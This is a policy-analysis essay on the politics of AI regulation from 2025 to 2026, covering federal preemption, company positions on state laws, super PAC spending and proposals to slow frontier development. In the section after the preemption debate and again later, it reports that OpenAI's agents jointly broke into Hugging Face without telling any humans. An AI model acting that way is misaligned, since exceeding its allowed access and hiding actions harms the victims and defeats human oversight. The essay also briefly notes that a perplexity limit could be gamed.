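Supporters of preemption kept trying after losing in the Senate. In November 2025 they tried to add it to the annual defence bill, and a draft executive order leaked. Leicht thought the White House was using the draft to push Congress to act. On 11 December Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a claim that federal rules already override some state laws. None of these efforts had produced a statute by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

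The White House also intervened against Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, as well as child-protection plans for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. A state House committee approved it unanimously. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

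Leicht had proposed a compromise in the autumn of 2025. Congress would override a fairly broad range of state AI laws and pass strong but narrow safety rules for the most advanced systems. He thought a federal copy of California's existing transparency law would not be enough for safety advocates, who should get at least light testing before release or some regulation of the developers themselves. In exchange, they would have to leave other causes, such as jobs and bias, out of the bill.

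His argument depends on the difference between blocking a law and passing one. Groups that worry about children or jobs have little reason to fight for rules on superintelligence. As the public pays more attention to AI, these groups gain influence and safety advocates become less important within their own coalition.

Suppose a children's group values a child-safety bill at 10 and the bill's clause on advanced AI at 1. The bill has a 50 percent chance of passing with the clause and a 60 percent chance without it, because some opponents would stop opposing it. Keeping the clause is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 to the group, and dropping it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the group drops it. The group would defend the clause only if it valued the clause at more than 2.

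The same example suggests that a better test of the framing account than the 2025 vote is whether a group stands by its allies at some loss to itself. If working with safety advocates had raised the clause's value to the children's group from 1 to 3, keeping the clause would be worth 6.5 to the group, and it would stand by them despite the loss. Joint support for a law is weaker evidence. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against the spread of sexual deepfakes with wide support from both parties, but hardly anyone needed a new goal to oppose such images.

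Leicht's critics within the coalition rejected the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, joined the progressive groups Demand Progress and Public Citizen in sending House Democrats a petition with more than 25,000 signatures. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen says that Congress should override the states "under no circumstances". He argues that states have led the response to AI's harms and can act faster than Congress. He also wants a comprehensive federal law, but one that supplements state laws.

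Part of this disagreement is about the odds of getting a strong federal law later. Suppose the deal is worth 6 to a safety advocate. If she refuses it, she keeps state laws worth 3 and has a probability *p* of later getting a strong federal law worth 10. Refusing is worth 3 + 10*p*, so she should take the deal only if *p* is below 0.3. Leicht expected neither political organising nor an alarming incident to produce such a law, so he would put *p* low. A more hopeful advocate with the same goals, who put *p* above 0.3, would refuse. Public Citizen may have a simpler reason to refuse. If it values the state laws at 7, because they also protect workers and children, it should refuse however small *p* is.

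Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a trade of this kind in their draft bill of June 2026, but state legislators and some safety advocates objected to the terms. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Twelve days after the draft appeared, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the three-year preemption in court to attack state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in a later debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

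The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules into a separate FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. That bill would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including independent audits and incident reporting. Its content had some support on both sides. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that large developers and safety advocates both favoured disclosure and outside audits.

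Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the federal law would set only a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that she may go ahead without him. Her goals need not have changed since July, because she had accepted preemption to get Republican support, and in a House with at least 259 Democrats she no longer needs that support. She may need it again because 56 Democratic senators are too few to overcome a filibuster and the president can veto the bill.

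Leicht's forecast therefore looks partly right a year later. Public attention moved to jobs and children, as he expected, and no federal law on advanced AI has passed. But he expected the midterms to leave less room for rules on advanced AI, and the leading bill has become stronger on it since the election. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

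### After the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 may have helped to upset that forecast. Large numbers of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without telling any human. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) credits the resignation with prompting the heads of Anthropic and other AI companies to call for a slowdown.

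The timing helps to separate the effect of the break-in from that of the campaign about everyday harms. Opponents had already blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and most voters already opposed having one nearby, so the break-in cannot explain that opposition. It could, however, have changed beliefs about whether companies can control advanced AI, and the clearest later changes concern that question. Trahan's revised bill would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Because the election took place between the break-in and the revised bill, the break-in may have prompted these provisions and the new majority may have made it possible to propose them.

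Both accounts allow for such learning, but it did not settle who or what was to blame. Weeks after the disclosures, the factions that Texas Public Radio describes still disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how to govern it.

Trump was not immediately persuaded either. On 14 September, after both the break-in and Coxon's resignation, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Yet on 29 September he signed an accord with AI companies that contained voluntary safety commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

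In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht had suggested why the White House might move. He argues that technology investors and executives gained their influence over Trump's AI policy while few voters cared about it. Unlike religious conservatives, they do not bring a large bloc of voters in important states, so their influence should shrink once AI becomes a major issue, even if Trump's own goals stay the same. Critics in Trump's base had been complaining for a year. In November 2025, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Semafor (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*) that the policy was unpopular because Trump's main adviser represented Big Tech.

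A complete reversal would have been politically risky, though. Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that if Republicans turned against AI, they could break up their alliance between the technology right and the populists. A voluntary accord lets them avoid choosing between the two groups. Populists can point to a promise of safeguards, and the companies face no new law. Several of the companies' leaders had just called for a slowdown themselves.

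Trump's later statements also suggest that his public position changed more than his preferences. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The White House then added some specifics to the accord, announcing on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a few weeks after the Democrats take over Congress.

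## Where commercial stakes test the account

Six AI companies agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors. They may have wanted the audits or feared what the new Congress would do if they refused, and their promise would look the same either way. Companies are the hardest case for the framing account because hardly anyone disputes that they want profit, they employ people to calculate it, and the sums in AI are enormous. If a company's finances are enough to predict which laws it supports, framing adds little to the explanation.

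### Four positions

In 2023 the political scientists Irja Vormedal and Jonas Meckling proposed a way to tell whether a company that supports a law really wants it. They consider both the company's preference, which they infer from how it makes money, and whether legislators, other groups and the public lean towards reform.

| | Climate against reform | Climate in favour of reform |
|---|---|---|
| Company would lose from reform | Opposition | Strategic support |
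| Company would gain from reform | Disengagement | Sincere support |

A company that would lose from a reform fights it while the company can still win. Once the reform looks likely, the company may do better to publicly support a mild version and influence the details. A company that would gain may keep quiet while the reform has no chance, because speaking up would make enemies for nothing.

Political pressure moves companies from the left column to the right. It can come from the threat of a harsher rule, from activists who attack a company's brand, or from competitors who have already changed sides. Vormedal and Meckling expect such pressure to produce only strategic support, which may end when the pressure does. Changes in policy or the market can move a company from the top row to the bottom by altering what it earns. For example, as large English textile mills switched to steam power,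 they came to support the Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labour. Their smaller, water-driven competitors depended more on children.

Part of this account is true by definition. If political pressure doesn't change which policy a company prefers, any support the pressure produces must be strategic. But evidence can test the claim that companies that stand to profit from a reform will keep supporting it when the others stop.

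### Coal, gas and fuel economy

Vormedal and Meckling examined American electricity companies, oil and gas producers, and car makers from the mid-1990s to 2020. In the 1990s the leading companies in all three industries fought climate policy together. By 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, many of them had changed sides.

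Duke Energy generated nearly 70 percent of its electricity from coal and American Electric Power 84 percent, so both stood to lose from a cap on emissions. But states were writing their own rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency had announced that it would regulate emissions if Congress did not. Both companies came to support a cap on favourable terms. Duke's chief executive compared the issue to a parade that you could either let trample you or lead and "pretend it's yours". Duke joined a coalition whose draft became a model for the House bill.

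These companies' support depended on free permits that would cover most of their costs. Exelon, by contrast, generated over 90 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and expected to gain the equivalent of 36 percent of its operating income. It left the US Chamber of Commerce to protest the Chamber's opposition to regulating emissions.

The bill failed in the Senate, and in 2014 the Obama administration proposed to cut power stations' emissions by regulation instead. American Electric Power, whose energy mix was still 70 percent coal, said the plan was "too much too soon". Dominion Resources, whose energy mix went from 47.5 percent coal in 2006 to 15 percent in 2017 as gas became cheap, supported it. When the Trump administration replaced the plan with a weaker one, nine utilities challenged the replacement in court.

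General Motors shows the opposite pattern. In 2011, soon after a government bailout, it supported a fuel economy target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. It sided with Trump when he relaxed the target, then returned to the stricter one within a few weeks of his 2020 election loss, although its cars had hardly changed in that time.

These cases support the claim about durability, though not perfectly. The utilities that went to court spoke up in a hostile climate, when the table implies they would stay silent. American Electric Power dropped its support while Obama was still president, so the pressure had not eased.

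The method also makes framing hard to detect. Vormedal and Meckling inferred a company's interests from its coal plants or the efficiency of its cars, and mostly called its support sincere if it matched those interests. They would therefore classify a company as strategic if someone had talked it into a mistaken view of its interests. They do allow that companies learn what a policy is worth to them, and they cite Woll on airlines. The cleaner utilities probably worked out their gains during years of negotiation over the cap.

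*Enemy of My Enemy*, an article on companies that support climate rules, argues that firms may prefer strict regulation if it costs their competitors sufficiently more than it costs them. Suppose a testing rule costs a large AI developer 5 units and drives customers worth 8 units away from a smaller rival. The developer gains 3 units if those customers come to it, but loses 5 if they switch to a free Chinese model. It cannot tell from its accounts which will happen, so an AI company's stake in regulation is harder to measure than that of a company that owns coal plants.

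### Three state laws

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly audits. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

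The laws that followed required much less. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but does not require outside audits. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes New York's RAISE Act as likewise requiring companies to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after bringing it closer to California's law.

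| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it before the final vote | A co-founder called it too broad; the company supported it once Hochul signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or European compliance instead; welcomed the law after signing | Supported it once Hochul signed |
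| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed |

OpenAI acted much like Duke Energy. It fought a demanding bill that it had a good chance of stopping, and accepted mild ones when some law was likely to pass. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, SB 53 was about to take effect, so a second, similar law would add little to OpenAI's burden.

Anthropic's record is harder to classify. The company endorsed SB 53 while the White House was hostile to state AI laws, which seems to count towards sincerity. But the political climate in California favoured the bill, and Anthropic already published much of what it demanded. Anthropic gave SB 1047 conditional support only after the bill's author had weakened it, partly at the company's request. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, goes beyond both bills by asking that developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent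 evaluators.

### Europe's national champions

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a French start-up less than a year old, and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

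The negotiators were discussing a system of tiers that placed the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, nearly all of them American. If the two small developers had thought only of their present size, they might have welcomed a law that burdened OpenAI and spared its smaller competitors. But Mistral hoped to build top-tier models itself, so its stake depended on how large it expected to become. The governments had their own reason to help, because they wanted Europe to have AI companies that did not depend on the United States. Italy joined the other two governments although it had no company as prominent as theirs.

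They won only part of what they wanted. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. A model falls into this top tier by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open models outside the top tier are exempt from some duties.

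The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them. The code of conduct was kept as a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later, but left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

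Mistral's later behaviour suggests it accepted the code without much enthusiasm. In July 2025 its chief executive signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, and about a week later the company said it would sign the code. In February 2024 it had agreed a partnership with Microsoft, weeks after benefiting from the argument that Europe needed independent developers.

### Advertisements about something else

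In the United States, the companies' disagreement became a contest between political funds. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants one national set of rules. Gage lists contributions of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

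Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave the network's non-profit arm $40 million in all. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that the money could not go towards elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network's super PACs.

Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of talking about whatever voters cared about and not mentioning the industry. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the super PAC's advertisements called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In New York, the super PAC's Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, for having worked at Palantir, a software company that works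 for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* quotes a former Palantir employee, who pointed out that viewers who disliked the company would not suspect that people with a large stake in it had paid for the advertisement. The donors used a technique William Riker would have recognised: they opposed Bores because of AI regulation but wanted Democrats to think about immigration when they voted.

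These advertisements are good evidence that the donors knew what they wanted. The donors picked a different frame for each party while their aim stayed the same, as a bargaining theorist would expect. Their spending on these frames also suggests they thought that what an election was about could affect who won.

Bores lost the primary in June, but the advertisements may not have been the reason. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, so the side that spent less won. The win also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain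 ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) found from federal filings that the fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| General election | Lost all three competitive races it chose | Democrats won, most Republicans lost |

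Federal records up to 6 November cover only direct spending on particular races, so they show lower totals of $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the safety groups and their populist allies combined.

Leading the Future's 41 victories are evidence of its influence only to the extent that its candidates needed help. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how a fund can build such a record by backing favourites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Sledge found that the AI funds had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races, while they spent $21.3 million on Bores's primary alone.

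Public First's results are also weak evidence about the appeal of regulation, since they followed the national swing to the Democrats. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures.

Some candidates accepted the industry's help and then took their own positions on AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but Donalds supported state AI rules that the fund's donors opposed. The fund had no way to hold him to a bargain, if there was one, and it could not keep AI out of the news even if its advertisements avoided the subject. Two-thirds of American voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

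### Proposals to slow down

By the autumn several of the companies were asking for limits on themselves. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. This is a change of belief for which he gave evidence.

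Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all expressed support but committed to rather little. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

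- Developers would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A much stronger model could not help to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government could block training or use when a model's abilities had outrun the safeguards.

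Anthropic took some steps at once. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and held back new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. It also adopted a waiting period of only 14 days.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, attributes Anthropic's support for such rules to a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", an accusation he made in October 2025 (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). In August 2026 he said that testing before release would work like the government offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that China would win as a result. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video start-up, makes a related complaint about the November plan in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With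 A Press Office* (2026), arguing that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

The charge is plausible because the leaders would lose little from a slowdown that binds everyone. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If the leader alone waits six weeks, it loses about half its lead, but if both wait, the lead stays the same. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products may break competition law, which is presumably why he says that some forms of coordination would need government support. That request fits George Stigler's view that industries sought regulation to limit competition.

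But a developer that honestly feared a disaster would ask for the same thing. Suppose two developers each get 1 if both race and 3 if both wait. If only one waits, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. They can each get 3 only through an agreement that binds them both. The calculation is the same whether racing is bad because it could end in catastrophe or because it is ruinously expensive.

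The details of a company's proposal reveal more about its motives than the fact that it wants a law. Free permits were the sign that Duke Energy wanted something in return for its support. An AI company that wanted a law for its own protection would probably ask for immunity from lawsuits or a ban on stricter state laws. Amodei asks for neither. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. OpenAI's framework of June 2026 looks more like a trade. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend.

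Other parts of Amodei's plan would clearly help Anthropic by weakening its cheapest competitors, who are in China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and act against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. These measures are also a logical part of the plan, because a slowdown in America would be hard to defend if Chinese developers caught up.

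Le Pogam's objection is weaker than it first appears, because the rules would cover frontier developers and not a small video company. It is stronger for a company that wants to become a frontier developer, which would have to pay for assessments and evaluators before it had the revenue to cover them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up.

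Critics on the other side think the plan requires too little. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. No company that builds frontier models has supported such a ban, which would take away these companies' most valuable future product.

### Measuring the limit

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

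Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability for every word that might come next. If it gave the words that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model assigns two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16 = 4. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models until their developer had met the conditions.

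Perplexity is attractive as a single measure because companies can compute it easily and it falls fairly steadily as models grow. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that it misses much of what makes models capable. Developers also improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4, and one could then spend months learning by trial and error to find security flaws in software. That model would become far more dangerous with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text.

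Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company could stay within a limit by making its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without weakening its other abilities.

A perplexity limit would favour whichever company could gain most from reinforcement learning, and a waiting period would favour whichever relied least on its own models for research. Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies those are. Anthropic's own rule would restrict Anthropic too, since Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure, so the two companies may be arguing about a real technical problem. But each has proposed the kind of limit it finds easier to accept, or at least has not proposed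 one that would hurt it more than the other company.

### Rivals with the same business

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed on SB 1047, even though they build similar models, sell them to many of the same customers and are subject to the same laws. Their disagreement is the best evidence in this field against the simplest form of the fixed-interest account, on which commercial stakes determine positions.

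A bargaining theorist can look for smaller differences in commercial interest. Anthropic has made safety part of its brand. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Supporting regulation is therefore partly a way for Anthropic to hire engineers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many young companies, which have more reason than Anthropic to fear the cost of compliance.

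These explanations are reasonable but a little too easy, because similar reasoning could explain the opposite position just as well. A company with the best safety record might oppose regulation because it would erase the company's advantage by forcing competitors to become equally safe. The explanations also don't show why Anthropic chose that brand. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed about safety. They seem to have had different beliefs about the danger, and perhaps different goals, before there was any AI law to support or oppose.

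Founders' convictions support the framing account less than they might seem to, because founders who arrive with those convictions have interests that predate the political fight. To support the account, an argument would have to change a company's view of its interests while its business stayed the same.

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 to proposing limits on superintelligence. This shift is the obvious test case, but almost everything else had changed too. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, eight state attorneys general had sued it in October over harm to children, and the Democrats had won Congress. Vormedal and Meckling would call this political pressure and expect strategic support. The break-in also gave OpenAI new evidence about what its models might do, which could have changed its preference without changing its interest.

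The employees' protest over Brockman's donation is probably the closest match to the framing account. A company's position depends on whom its managers need to keep, and AI companies need researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. The staff objected to helping defeat the legislator who wrote a safety law. If they had come to see the donation as a question of what kind of company they worked for, framing changed the donation's consequences for Brockman, though his own view of regulation may have stayed the same.

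### Telling sincere from strategic support

A company's support is more believable if it requires a sacrifice that a company only pretending to be supportive would have refused to make. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

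Yet *AI: Reset to Zero*, Michael Parekh's newsletter, cites Reuters in reporting that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have bought for other reasons, including other parts of the announcement. Still, a sacrifice that raises the company's value is weak evidence of sincerity. A 14-day waiting period is also weak evidence from a company that thinks the law should require at least 60 days. Anthropic also used part of the delay to protect the new model from theft, which it would want to do anyway. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue for its mission, but outsiders would need to know how much it gave up and what it got in return.

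Support should also be the same in private as in public. Some of the oil companies that backed the cap on emissions in 2009 stayed in a trade association that was working to undermine it. In May 2023 Altman asked American senators for an agency to license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. A company can consistently want one kind of rule and not another, but the lobbying makes the public request look less like a general wish for oversight. Similarly, OpenAI supported the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while its president, Brockman, was helping to fund the campaign against the law's author. Brockman gave the money personally, so the company can say the position was his.

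Mowshowitz, who broadly favours the November plan, writes that Anthropic produced one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. If a company can satisfy a law with a separate document, it gives up very little by supporting that law. Mowshowitz adds that the developers who promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

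Persistence is probably the best test, because a company cannot pass it with one well-timed announcement. The pressure on AI companies eased in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and Congress considered overriding state AI laws. That March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from those state laws. In May, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", two years after he had asked for licensing. By the autumn of 2026, with the public alarmed, he was again asking for limits. Altman may have sincerely changed his mind twice, but both changes matched the political climate. General Motors had earlier followed the same pattern on fuel economy.

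Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state laws in 2025, when agreeing with the White House would have been easier. It did not pass a similar test in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to halt training if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. Its view of preemption also shifted with events. In June 2026 it was willing to let a federal law override state laws on a few specific safety functions, but after the Democrats' victory Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum.

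Pressure on AI companies is rising, so almost any of them has a reason to sound cooperative. A better time to judge them would be after a failed bill or a quiet year. If a company still delayed model releases, paid for evaluators and lobbied for the liability it now accepts, when nobody was likely to force it to, it would be hard to argue that it had cooperated only because of the pressure.
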